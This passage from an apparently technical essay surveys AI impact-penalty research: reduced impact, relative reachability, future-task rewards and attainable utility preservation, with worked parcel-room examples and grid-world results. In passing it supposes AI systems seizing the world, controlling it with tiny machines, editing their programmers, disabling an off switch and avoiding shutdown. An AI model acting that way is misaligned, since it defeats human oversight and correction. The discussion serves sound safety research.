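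Taken literally, the formula has a flaw, because irrelevant random variables shrink the penalty. Suppose that in the parcel room, without the robot, the vase would stay whole and the door shut, and there is an even chance that somebody will switch on the lamp. If the robot breaks the vase, the probability of "vase whole, door shut, lamp off" falls from 0.5 to 0, so R is 0.5. Now add ten coin tosses that have nothing to do with the robot. The probability of the vase being whole is now spread evenly over 2<sup>11</sup> = 2,048 combinations, each of which falls from 1/2,048 to 0 when the robot breaks the vase, so R is about 0.0005. Each irrelevant variable halves the penalty, although the point of adding variables was to make the AI more careful.

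Adding up the differences avoids this. *The mathematics of reduced impact*, an earlier blog post (Armstrong, 2012), suggested a sum of this kind. Half the sum is 1 for the broken vase, with or without the coin tosses, but it is also 1 for opening the door, whether or not the agent also breaks the vase and burns down the house. Armstrong wanted something like this, for the same reason that you don't average the reports when one security camera shows an intruder and the others don't. The result works more like a ban on any foreseeable change to a measured variable than like a penalty that grows with the amount of change.

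Armstrong and Levinstein also sketched penalties that don't depend on a chosen set of variables. One treats an AI as low-impact if it is undetectable, just as an inhabitant of nineteenth-century London who left no trace that remains today probably had very little impact. They imagine giving an ideal reasoner random pieces of data from, say, fifty years in the future and recording how much it needs to tell whether the AI was ever on. (As printed, this number is higher for a less detectable AI, so the penalty would have to decrease as the number increases.) Another penalty compares only the shapes of the two probability distributions, on the theory that a powerful AI would make the future unusually predictable. They admit that an AI might produce a distribution with the right shape over a world entirely devoted to its own goal.

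### Is a list of a billion things still a list?

Armstrong and Levinstein's main proposal, "twenty billion questions", is still a list, but the items on it don't have to be things anyone cares about. In the discussion under *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong argued that thousands of such constraints are easy to come up with, while it is very hard to spell out what we mean by "life". An item such as air pressure in Dhaka serves to detect large impacts, because an AI that took over the world would find it hard to leave a billion assorted things undisturbed. Naiff and Goel defend such stand-ins by pointing out that we would count the disappearance of the moon as a high impact even if we didn't care about the moon itself, because so much else would change with it.

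The list therefore gets around the enumeration problem for takeovers, because designers who can't name everything they value can still name many things that a takeover would probably disturb. But it doesn't protect the vase, since a robot can break a vase without affecting the rotation of Io. To protect the vase, the designers would need variables inside the room that are fine enough to distinguish a vase from its pieces, and similar variables for everything else of that size that anybody values. They would then be either writing the original list of everything they value or measuring everything, including the 500 patches of wall.

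The variables can't be wholly arbitrary either. Armstrong wanted ones that small disturbances affect only unpredictably, that large disturbances affect predictably, and that would probably catch an AI misbehaving. He called this a tall order and worried mainly that designers might not find enough of them. A commenter replied with a remark by the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, that one way to design software is to make it so complicated that it has no obvious deficiencies. Armstrong's best answer was that, because u is bounded and easy to satisfy, an AI has almost nothing to gain from a takeover, so even a small risk of tripping one of the wires should deter it.

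### Letting the parcel through

Telling a robot to keep the whole world similar also discourages it from doing its task, since moving a parcel across the room changes the world. Designers could start with the weight on the impact penalty, μ, so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein don't consider this especially safe. The AI might stay idle through a million settings and become dangerous at the next. There may be no safe setting in between, because even the news that an AI has done something could affect economic policy or the development of later AIs.

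They prefer to exempt the intended effect, which designers can usually describe much better than the harms. If the AI's job is to send a message, the penalty can compare the world where the AI sends it with one where the AI is off and a random generator happens to produce the same message. The AI then has to avoid influencing the world in any other way, but the penalty doesn't limit how dangerous the message itself can be.

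A stricter version makes the exemption depend on the result. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, or, if it is off, the stock is chosen at random. A year later, the AI's owners announce whether that stock did better than all the others. The penalty compares worlds where the AI was on and the pick succeeded with worlds where the AI was off and the pick still succeeded. A random pick would succeed one time in a thousand, and the world after a lucky guess is fairly ordinary. The AI is therefore allowed to make success much more likely, but everything else should look as it would have after a lucky guess.

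This also helps with offsetting, as when the AI cures cancer and then kills people. If the baseline is a world where the cure turned up without the AI, the death rate has already fallen there, so the killings would increase the penalty. Likewise, the recipient of the parcel switches on the lamp in both worlds, so the robot has no reason to switch it off. However, Armstrong and Levinstein want success without the AI to be reasonably likely. That condition can be met for picking stocks, but a random choice would not cure cancer even one time in a thousand.

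"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" has a cleverer scheme for effects that are too unlikely to happen by luck. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, each work out one coordinate for a laser that has to deflect an asteroid. Alice considers only worlds in which Bob is off. The laser will miss in those worlds anyway, so giving the right coordinate has little impact, and she gives it. Bob reasons the same way about Alice, and the laser hits. But this works only while neither can find out that the other is on. If they met, each would have to explain away the evidence that the other was on, and nobody knows what they would do next.

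### Every action changes the weather

A commenter on *The mathematics of reduced impact* suggested trying the idea in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off by simple rules. An agent would control a 5-by-5 patch, and its impact would be the number of squares that differ between the futures with and without it. Armstrong doubted this would be much use, because small differences spread chaotically. They can do so in the real world too. In an example from Armstrong and Levinstein, an AI gives a capricious voter apricots for breakfast instead of biscuits, the voter picks Alice over Bob, and Alice wins a very close election.

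On the page about *low impact*, Yudkowsky worries that an agent whose every action will rearrange the whole atmosphere may as well send a hurricane wherever it chooses.

Armstrong replies that the AI should compare probabilities instead of outcomes. It must first estimate the probability of each future with and without itself, then subtract. If breakfast will move next year's hurricanes somewhere unknown, the two futures differ a great deal, but the probability of a hurricane in Florida is about the same in each. Steering a hurricane on purpose would change the probability, so it would count. One of Naiff and Goel's formulas seems to take these steps in the wrong order, because it finds the largest difference between the two futures' variables and then averages. If ten of those variables behave like independent coin tosses, at least one will differ 99.9% of the time, whatever the AI does.

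Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, supported Armstrong on this point with a simple model. In it, a hurricane happens if an odd number of small events occur, so changing any one event always creates or prevents a hurricane. Suppose your sneeze is one of these events, and there are 500 others, independent of each other and each with a 1% chance of happening. If you don't sneeze, the probability of a hurricane is ½(1 − 0.98<sup>500</sup>), or about 49.998%. If you do, it is about 50.002%. The sneeze therefore determines whether the hurricane happens but barely changes its probability.

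This seems right to me as mathematics, but it makes impact depend on what the AI can predict.

The *low impact* page discusses whether an AI may then release poison as long as it doesn't know who will get hurt. The AI can foresee that more people will fall ill, but this rules out the release only if somebody has included the number of people who fall ill as one of the variables.

### Forcing the world back onto its path

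Yudkowsky's main objection in the discussion of *The mathematics of reduced impact* was that an AI might keep the world similar by controlling it. He expected it to spread tiny machines everywhere to cancel its own butterfly effects and keep the measured variables on their expected course. A huge penalty covering the whole world seemed to him likely to produce something that would exert "lots and lots of power". The page on *low impact* gives another example, in which an AI edits its programmers so that they do what they would have done if it had stayed idle.

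Christiano answered that the AI can always do nothing. If u lies between 0 and 1 and idleness has no penalty, any plan with a penalty above 1 scores worse than idleness. The designers therefore need a penalty that is at least 1 for the tiny machines but low enough for some modest plan that the plan is still worthwhile. Armstrong added that the penalty should be based on the largest deviation at any moment, so that an AI that seized the world and then put everything back would still be penalized for the seizure.

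The critics then considered effects that an AI could foresee. Suppose researchers ask a question-answering AI whether a certain program ever halts. The AI knows that the answer will prove a theorem, which will lead to new physics and then to a new source of energy. The researchers would also learn something if it refused to answer. In Yudkowsky's variant, the answer will make a researcher break up with a partner, and the AI goes to extreme lengths to reunite them.

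Designers can make silence harmless by having a random event occasionally blank out the AI's answer. The researchers can't distinguish a refusal from that accident, so the baseline already includes their reaction to it. The AI will then prefer silence to reuniting the couple, unless it can reunite them without foreseeably disturbing any measured variable. It might manage that with few variables, but with very many it may never find an answer worth giving. Armstrong accepted that an AI able to predict how its own success would move the Dow Jones would do nothing. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Safe impact measure*, requires a measure to capture every change to anything a human might care about, without so many false alarms that no plan counts as low-impact.

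Christiano's example avoids most of these difficulties by being very modest. An AI works in an insulated box, writes its answer in one protected place, and is destroyed after half an hour. The penalty covers only the world outside the box during the first hour, and people read the answer after that hour. Yudkowsky asked what this added to an AI that cares only about the next hour and whose computer the designers then blow up. Christiano agreed that it was just a formal way of saying "stay in the box". He was also more doubtful than Armstrong that a generally useful notion of low impact exists.

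Armstrong himself later became more doubtful. In *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*, he wrote that attempts to keep the rest of the universe the same, including his own, make sense only if somebody marks some descriptions of the world as important and others as unimportant. Otherwise an agent has no more reason to preserve the vases in a room than its convection currents. His many failures had convinced him that drawing this distinction is much harder than the rest of the problem. He still thought it easier than defining human values in full, because people who disagree about morality mostly agree about vases and convection currents. In a starker example from Naiff and Goel, Gandhi and Hitler would both have said that invading Poland was a high-impact act.

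## Can preserving which states remain reachable replace the list?

Without knowing anything about what people value, a robot can learn that an opened door can be shut again but a broken vase can't be mended. If it only did things it could undo, its owner could get back whatever she cared about, and nobody would need to list those things.

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) built this idea into a learning method. Their agent learns two policies together, one for attempting the task and a reset policy that earns reward for returning the world to the way it started. Before taking an action for the task, the agent uses what the reset policy has learned to estimate how well it could recover afterwards. In the simplest case, this estimate is the probability of getting back. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the agent abandons the attempt and resets the world. In a small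 grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of resets from outside by 78% without increasing the number of steps the agent needed to solve the task. The main purpose was to spare people from resetting robots between attempts, but Eysenbach and colleagues also argued that reversible actions are safe because the agent can always undo them.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that an agent that can still reach its initial state can have lost only a limited amount of value on the goal its designers intended, because it could return to the start and pursue that goal from there. For example, if rewards are never negative, the way back takes three steps and the discount factor is 0.9, the agent keeps at least 0.9³, or 73%, of the value it had at the start, whatever the true goal is. But the same work notes that irreversible changes often put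 the initial state out of reach.

Some irreversible changes are part of the task, such as breaking eggs for an omelette. A penalty for being unable to return to the starting state then stops working. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, point out that breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire incur the same penalty. Once the agent has cracked the first egg, it can't return to the start, so burning the kitchen down adds no further penalty.

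### Counting the lost states

To tell the egg from the fire, we need to know how much has become irreversible. In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues begin by defining the *reachability* of a state y from a state x:

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

Here N<sub>π</sub>(x;y) is the number of steps policy π takes to get from x to y, 𝔼 is the average over chance events, and the maximum is over all policies. The discount factor γ<sub>r</sub> makes distant states count as less reachable. If it is 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.73. The agent's current state has a reachability of 1, and a state it can never get to has a reachability of 0. If γ<sub>r</sub> is 1, distance doesn't matter, and R is the highest probability of ever getting to y.

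The simplest deviation measure built on this is *unreachability*, which is how hard it has become to get to the baseline state s′<sub>t</sub> from the current state s<sub>t</sub>:

$$d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$$

A single irreversible act takes this to its maximum of 1, so it has the same fault as the egg and the fire. *Relative reachability* instead looks at every state the agent might want to get to:

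$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

The penalty is the average loss of reachability across all |S| states. The loss for each state is its reachability from the baseline minus its reachability from the agent's current state, or zero if the state has become easier to reach.

In the parcel room, with γ<sub>r</sub> = 1, the robot can reach all eight states from the baseline. Once it breaks the vase, it can no longer reach the four states in which the vase is whole. The reachability of each of those four falls from 1 to 0, so the penalty is 4/8 = 0.5. If the robot opens the door instead, it can still reach all eight states, so the penalty is 0.

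Adding a second vase to the room brings the number of states to 16. Breaking one vase puts 8 of them out of reach, and breaking both puts 12 out of reach. The last column of this table uses γ<sub>r</sub> = 0.9 and assumes each change takes the robot one step.

| Change | Unreachability, undiscounted | Relative reachability, undiscounted | Relative reachability, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the door | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
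| Breaking one vase | 1 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| Breaking both vases | 1 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

With discounting, opening the door incurs a small penalty, because every state with the door shut is now one step further away. The penalty is a tenth of that for breaking a vase. If the robot could glue the vase back together, the penalty for breaking it would be somewhere in between, depending on how long the repair took.

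This partly solves the problem of the 500 patches of wall, where counting changed variables made turning on the lamp look worse than breaking the vase. Under undiscounted relative reachability, turning on the lamp has no penalty because the robot can switch it off again and all the patches go dark, so nobody has to specify that the patches are unimportant. Breaking the vase still has a penalty of 0.5, however many patches the description includes.

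Comparing state by state also detects when an agent's actions replace one reachable state with another. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' worked examples, a world contains only two vases. One would have broken by default, but the agent saves it and breaks the other. The agent can reach two states either way, so counting reachable states would miss the damage. *Empowerment*, a measure of how much control an agent has over its surroundings, would miss it too. Relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.25, because one state that was reachable by default no longer is.

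However, the penalty levels off as the damage grows. In a room full of vases, the penalty for breaking k of them is 1 − (1/2)<sup>k</sup>. It is 0.5 for one vase and almost exactly 1 for a hundred, so breaking a hundred counts as only twice as bad as breaking one. If the task requires the robot to break nine, the tenth adds about 0.001. This is much better than plain unreachability, where the tenth adds nothing, but the robot would still break it to save a little time.

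### A box, a belt and a plate of sushi

In a 2019 revision of the paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested these measures in small grid worlds. Their agent used tabular Q-learning, keeping a separate estimate of the value of each action in each state. It trained for 10,000 episodes, gradually reducing random exploration over the first 9,000. They tried every combination of the three baselines (starting state, inaction and stepwise inaction) and three deviation measures: unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility, which generalizes relative reachability from reaching states to pursuing any reward function. They scored the behaviour they wanted as 1 and the behaviour they feared as 0, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. For each penalty, they used the weight β that gave the best score.

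The Sushi world is the restaurant with the conveyor belt, and in the Vase world the agent has to rescue a vase from a belt. In the Box world, a box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right, where it can still be moved. But even then the agent ends up on the far side of the box and can't return to the exact state it started in.

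This table shows which worlds each combination failed in:

| Baseline | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Box | Sushi | Sushi |
| Inaction | Box, and Vase if discounted | Vase, unless undiscounted and counting only losses | Vase, at least some of the time |
| Stepwise inaction | Box | None | None |

Unreachability failed in the Box world with every baseline. Both routes made the starting state unreachable, so both received the maximum penalty and the agent took the shorter one. Relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1, because a box in a corner makes many more states unreachable than a box further to the right.

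Agents that fail in the Sushi world do so by interfering, which the starting-state baseline encourages. Unreachability passed this test only by accident. The belt keeps moving whatever the agent does, so the starting state is always out of reach and the penalty never changes. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Krakovna called this an artefact of the grid world.

The results in the Vase world depend on discounting. Lifting the vase off the belt is reversible, since the agent can put it back, so without discounting there is no penalty to offset. With discounting, the agent has a small penalty to offset while the vase is whole, because the inaction baseline's state, in which the vase is broken, is a few steps away. A version of relative reachability that counts gains as well as losses led to offsetting even without discounting, because rescuing the vase makes new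 states reachable.

Penalizing gains as well as losses helped in another test, where the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while those penalized for both left it alone. But penalizing gains also discourages the agent from making improvements that people would welcome.

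These experiments are good evidence about which incentives a penalty creates, but weaker evidence that it prevents damage. Only the Box world has damage for a penalty to prevent. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the Sushi world and 0.98 in the Vase world, so those two mostly test for problems that the penalty itself causes.

### Tasks that nobody has set yet

Krakovna said on AXRP that relative reachability had seemed intuitively right to her but "a bit ad hoc". The 2020 paper tries to derive something like it from why side effects matter. Breaking the vase matters because someone may later want the robot to put flowers in it, and it wouldn't matter if nobody ever used the room again.

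So Krakovna and colleagues treat the current task as the first of two. The other is an unknown future task, which starts from whatever state the agent leaves behind. On top of its task reward, the agent receives an auxiliary reward:

$$\beta D \sum_{g \in S} F(g)\, R(s; g)$$

Here s is the agent's current state. Each future task is to reach a particular state g, and F(g) is the probability of that task. Krakovna and colleagues make all these tasks equally likely. R(s; g) is the reachability of g as before, now with the discount factor γ. The factor D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ at each step before that, as if every step had a small chance of being the last. Without discounting, the sum in the parcel room is 1 while the vase is whole and 0.5 after it breaks. Eysenbach and colleagues' reversibility is the special case in which the only possible future task is to return to the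 start.

An agent with this reward has a reason to interfere, even in a world with only two states, "sushi on the plate" and "empty plate". If the agent does nothing, the plate becomes empty and stays empty, but the agent can also keep the sushi there. Both states are reachable while the sushi is on the plate, but only the empty plate is reachable once it is gone. The agent therefore does better by keeping the sushi there, unless the empty plate is at least 1/(1 − γ) times as likely as the sushi to be the future goal. With γ = 0.99, it would have to be at least 100 times as likely.

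To remove this incentive, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary *reference agent*, which follows a default policy, such as doing nothing, for as long as the real agent has been working. Both agents then head for the future goal in simulation. If one arrives first, it waits, and the real agent is rewarded only when both are there. If the goal is n steps from the real agent and n′ steps from the reference agent, the real agent's reward is γ<sup>max(n, n′)</sup>, averaged over chance events.

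In the reference agent's world, the customer has eaten the sushi. The reference agent therefore never completes a task that involves the sushi, so the real agent gains nothing by saving it. The filter removes every future task that would have been impossible by default.

In a deterministic world, where chance plays no part, this brings us back to relative reachability, because

$$\gamma^{\max(n,n')} = \gamma^{n'} - \max(\gamma^{n'} - \gamma^{n},\, 0)$$

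The last term is the loss that relative reachability averages over states. The term before it depends only on the reference agent, which the real agent can't influence, so maximizing this reward means keeping the relative reachability penalty low. The two methods still differ slightly in timing. With relative reachability and the inaction baseline, a robot that has broken the vase is penalized at every step until the task ends, so it has a reason to hurry. In the future-task reward, the discounted weights add up to the same total however long the task takes.

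The new derivation also allows a precise definition of interference. An agent has an incentive to interfere if, with only the auxiliary reward and no task reward, some policy earns more than the default policy. Krakovna and colleagues proved that, with the filter, no policy does so in a deterministic world. In the proof, the exponent max(n, n′) is never less than n′, so the agent can never earn more than γ<sup>n′</sup> for any future task at any step. An agent that follows the default policy is always in the same state as the reference agent, so it earns exactly γ<sup>n′</sup> at every step.

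Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out that the condition only specifies which policy should come out best when there is no task. It doesn't rank the other policies, and their ranking matters once a task gives the agent a reason to leave the default. Krakovna agreed and said she had no good answer.

The theorem also fails to carry over to worlds with chance in them. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe a person who walks into the room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. Suppose the visitor's behavior is drawn separately in the simulation of the reference agent. If the real agent stays idle, the vase survives in both worlds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the real agent guards its own vase, the probability rises to 0.9, which gives the agent a reason to get in the visitor's way. Krakovna and colleagues would like to compare the agent with what would have happened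 on this particular occasion. A simulator can do that by reusing the same random numbers, but they say it is unclear how to do it outside a simulator.

They also gave up the stepwise baseline that had done well in 2019. The reference agent now does nothing from the start, so an agent that opens the front door still has a reason to shut it. This brings back the risk that the agent puts the rescued vase back on the belt. They rely on the task reward to prevent this offsetting, for instance by rewarding every state in which the vase is whole. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other side effects of those states. They add that many tasks have no clear point of completion, and that an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off.

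### Two boxes, three boxes

The tests in the 2020 paper reused the Sushi and Box worlds but used a different Vase world, where a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal. In two new worlds called Soko-coin, the agent has to collect two or three coins with the same number of boxes in the way. It can save time by pushing the boxes into positions it can't get them out of. Coins vanish when the agent collects them, so the task itself is irreversible.

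Krakovna and colleagues computed the future-task reward in two ways. The exact version stores a value for every state-goal pair. The learned version uses a small neural network to estimate the value from the current and goal states. The figures are the average number of interferences (for Sushi) or side effects (for the rest) per episode, over 10 seeds for the exact agents and 50 for the learned ones.

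| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no filter, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, filter, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, no filter, learned | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, filter, learned | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

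The reversibility agent did no better than an agent with no auxiliary reward in either Soko-coin world. Once it picks up a coin, it can no longer return to the starting state, so it has no incentive to be careful with the boxes. The exact future-task agent did no damage in any world it could handle, and the filter stopped it from interfering with the sushi.

With three boxes, the learned version cut side effects from 3 per episode to about 1.04. That left about 35% of them, compared with about 22% in the Box world and 27% with two boxes. Three worlds are too few to establish a trend, but the increase is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use the method in a house. The network was tiny, though, with a single hidden layer of 30 units on each side, and a modern one might do much better.

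This question seems to remain unanswered. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of relative reachability or the future-task reward in 2025 or 2026, and in 2021 Krakovna was still hoping for basic tests in more realistic settings, such as a simulated room with vases. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline in its own penalty, but most of the newer work is about plain reversibility. *Learning to Undo* (2025), for example, describes an agent that keeps a running estimate of how likely it is to return to a state within a fixed number of steps after taking a given action there.

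Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, tested how well methods of this kind work as mistakes become harder to undo. They built simulated tasks with adjustable irreversibility. In one, a robot arm moves objects around a table, and higher settings put the targets closer to the edge, beyond which the arm can't reach. For an agent that learned without outside resets, the share of runs that ended with the agent stuck rose from 0.10 to 0.95 as the setting increased. When they added a shelf within reach to catch the objects, that share was zero, although just as many objects went over the edge. In a navigation task with an inescapable trap, Eysenbach and colleagues' method got stuck in nearly every run at the highest setting. One method that plans with a learned model of the world eventually found a way past the trap, after falling into it while exploring.

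This matters for the enumeration problem because these agents learn which actions are irreversible largely by taking them. The agents in Krakovna and colleagues' grid worlds also learned this way, with thousands of episodes in which to push boxes into corners. A robot in a real room would need to know, before it broke a vase, that broken vases don't mend. It could get that knowledge from a model of the world someone else had trained, and today's models surely contain it, but then the quality of the protection would depend on the model.

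### Scratches, molecules and things that can be undone

Relative reachability compares every state with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of states. The parcel room has 8 states and 64 pairs. A room with 20 two-valued attributes has about a million states and a trillion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues accepted that the exact measure is intractable beyond grid worlds and suggested using a set of representative states.

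A finer description of the world also causes a problem that more computing power wouldn't solve. As Filan remarked, an agent can't return all the air molecules in a room to where they were. If the state includes their positions, any movement makes the earlier states permanently unreachable, and the penalty for walking past the vase is about as large as the penalty for breaking it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving the agent partial credit for reaching a state similar to the target. The credit is e<sup>−δ</sup>, where δ is the distance between the two states, so it is 1 for an exact match and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. But somebody has to choose how to measure distance, and that choice determines whether a room with a broken vase counts as similar to a room with a whole one.

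On AXRP, Krakovna proposed making the description as coarse as possible while still capturing every difference people care about. She hoped that a household robot would form suitable concepts as it learned to do chores for people, and that designers could then define the measure over those concepts. This would avoid a handwritten list, but the measure would protect only what the robot's concepts could represent.

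Even with a good description, every state counts equally. A scratch that the robot can't polish out of the floor puts half the states of the room out of reach, just as a broken vase does, so each gets a penalty of 0.5. Trivial changes escape the penalty only if they are reversible. Krakovna and Filan discussed Stuart Armstrong's example of a robot that can take a shortcut by knocking a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Reachability can't distinguish a spill of ordinary water, which nobody minds, from a spill of water that is special in some way, which may be a real loss.

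Krakovna and colleagues propose giving each state a weight, which the agent could learn from human feedback. The weights are a kind of list, though the agent helps to write it. By 2021 Krakovna thought that a measure that ignores human values probably can't be useful. She didn't think this ruled out the approach, since designers might be able to include some information about preferences without specifying all of them.

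The opposite mistake is to ignore a harm because the agent could undo it. Without discounting, a robot that locks someone in a room overnight receives no penalty as long as it could unlock the door, even if it never does. Discounting adds a small penalty, but its size depends on how many steps it takes to unlock the door, not on what the person inside went through.

Designers of software agents now face practical versions of this problem. *POLAR* (2026) scores an agent's actions by whether another action could reverse them or make up for them, and an action with effects outside the system scores zero. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes, from those that change nothing to those that nobody can undo. They don't treat reversibility as a substitute for judging how bad an action is, because an action may do serious harm before anyone makes up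 for it.

Their experiments also show that restoring an earlier state can itself do damage. They let an agent edit a file, had somebody else add to it, and then restored the saved copy. The file returned exactly to its starting state, but the other person's work was lost. The same thing happened when they undid the creation of a database table after someone had added a row to it. Both recoveries were perfect if judged only by whether they returned to the starting state. An inaction baseline would do somewhat better if the other person would have made the same addition anyway, but often that person makes the addition because of what the agent did.

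A fuller description of the state would catch some of these cases. Waghmare and Sufi note that people may remember a public message after the agent has deleted it. If the state included what people remember, sending the message would count as irreversible, as it should. But delivering the parcel would also count as irreversible, because the recipient would remember it.

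## Can preserving the ability to pursue random goals replace the list?

Designers usually get more than one chance to write an objective. If a factory robot drives to the wrong place, they can correct its reward function and send it out again. But if it breaks an expensive machine on the way, correcting the reward function won't undo the damage.

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues therefore treat specification as a repeated game. In each round, the designers supply a reward function, the agent works out a policy and follows it, and the designers correct the function after seeing what went wrong. The agent should do well by the correct reward function over the whole game, not just in one round. It doesn't need to know that function in the early rounds, as long as it can still pursue it once the designers supply it.

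*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of other, randomly chosen goals. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine interferes with every goal that needs the machine. An action that interferes with so many goals will probably interfere with the correct one too, and that interference should show up in a random sample of goals. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Alex Turner said the AUP paper's second big contribution, after the method itself, was its picture of designers correcting an agent over time.

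### From random goals to a penalty

An *auxiliary goal* is a reward function that serves only to measure what the agent could still achieve. Let Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) be the *attainable utility* of auxiliary goal i after action a in state s. This is the most discounted reward that the agent could collect for goal i by taking action a now and doing its best from then on. The penalty compares the action with the no-op, ∅:

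$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i} \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

This is another distance between states, like the ones based on atoms or variables, but each coordinate is how well the agent could do at some goal. An agent that does nothing always has a penalty of zero.

The raw sum grows with the number of auxiliary goals and the size of their rewards. To correct for this, Turner and colleagues usually divide it by the total attainable utility after a no-op, although designers could also divide by the penalty for some mild action. The agent's full reward is then

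$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

where R is the task reward and λ is the weight, the counterpart of β in relative reachability.

For an example, take the parcel room and draw two auxiliary goals by giving each of the eight states a random reward between 0 and 1:

| Vase | Door | Lamp | Goal A | Goal B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whole | shut | off | 0.3 | 0.5 |
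| whole | shut | on | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| whole | open | off | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| whole | open | on | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| broken | shut | off | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| broken | shut | on | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| broken | open | off | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| broken | open | on | 0.6 | 0.5 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, we can measure attainable utility by the long-run average reward per step, which depends only on the best state the robot can reach and stay in. While the vase is whole, the robot could get 0.9 for goal A. Once it is broken, the robot could get only 0.7, so breaking the vase lowers attainable utility by 0.2. For goal B, the best state gives 0.8 and has the vase broken anyway, so breaking it makes no difference. The penalty is 0.2 and the scale is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. With λ at 0.67, the value Turner and colleagues used by default, the robot loses 0.67 × 0.2/1.7, or about 0.079, in reward. Opening the door carries no penalty,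 because the robot can shut it again.

Nobody told the robot about vases. Goal B would even have it smash the vase, but this does little harm, because the robot only preserves its ability to pursue goal B. (It does dilute the penalty. With goal A alone, breaking the vase would cost about 0.15.)

The 0.079 is enough only if it exceeds what the robot gains by breaking the vase. Turner and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.996, at which a one-step detour reduces the robot's discounted reward by about 0.004, so the robot would go around the vase. At the factor of 0.9 from the first version of this example, the detour reduces it by 0.081, so the robot would break the vase.

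Roughly, λ represents how wrong the designers think the task reward might be. They can start with a high value and lower it, as with Armstrong and Levinstein's μ. By 2021, Turner had become less hopeful about using this approach to control very powerful AI. He said on AXRP that even if designers could reliably set the amount of impact, competing firms would each be tempted to allow a little more, and he expected somebody to allow too much.

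*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) does not use such a weight. Much like AUP, it averages the absolute changes in a set of auxiliary utilities, but it gives keeping that average low strict priority over the task instead of subtracting the average from the task reward. As with Weld and Etzioni's earlier software agent, no gain on the task can justify a larger disturbance.

AUP also relies on the no-op being harmless. Turner thought the no-op was a suitable standard where an idle agent would wait until somebody gave it the right goal. It works badly where the agent has to make irreversible choices quickly. In a world shaped like a branching tree, where the agent must always move forward, every action closes off some options and there is no real no-op.

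### Learning thirty goals at once

The agent in the example knew its attainable utilities, but an agent in an unfamiliar world has to learn them. Like Krakovna and colleagues, Turner and colleagues use tabular Q-learning, here with a separate table for each auxiliary goal. When the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′, it updates the table for auxiliary goal i like this:

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\left[R_i(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a') - Q_i(s,a)\right]$$

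The first two terms in the brackets are the reward that the goal assigns to this step and the discounted value of the best action available afterwards. The learning rate α sets how far the agent moves its old estimate towards their sum. The agent makes the same update for every auxiliary goal, because an action's outcome doesn't depend on the goal used to judge it. It then updates one more table for the task, with R<sub>AUP</sub> as the reward. With 30 auxiliary goals, it learns 31 tables from the same experience.

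The task table is learning from a reward that keeps changing, since the penalty depends on auxiliary estimates that are still improving. Turner and colleagues prove that the process nevertheless settles down with probability 1:

1. The auxiliary tables don't depend on the penalty, so each converges by the standard theorem about Q-learning.
2. The penalty is a finite sum of differences between entries in those tables, so it converges too. So does its ratio to the scale, provided that the scale converges to something above zero.
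3. Once R<sub>AUP</sub> stays within a small margin of its final value, the task table ends up close to the right values. The margin can be as small as we like.

The proof shows that the agent can learn the best policy for the modified reward, assuming finitely many states and actions, exploration that never stops entirely, and learning rates that shrink neither too fast nor too slowly. The experiments used a fixed rate of 1, which breaks the learning-rate condition but should matter little where actions have predictable results. The proof does not establish that the learned policy is careful, and it does not cover damage the agent does while learning.

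### Five small worlds

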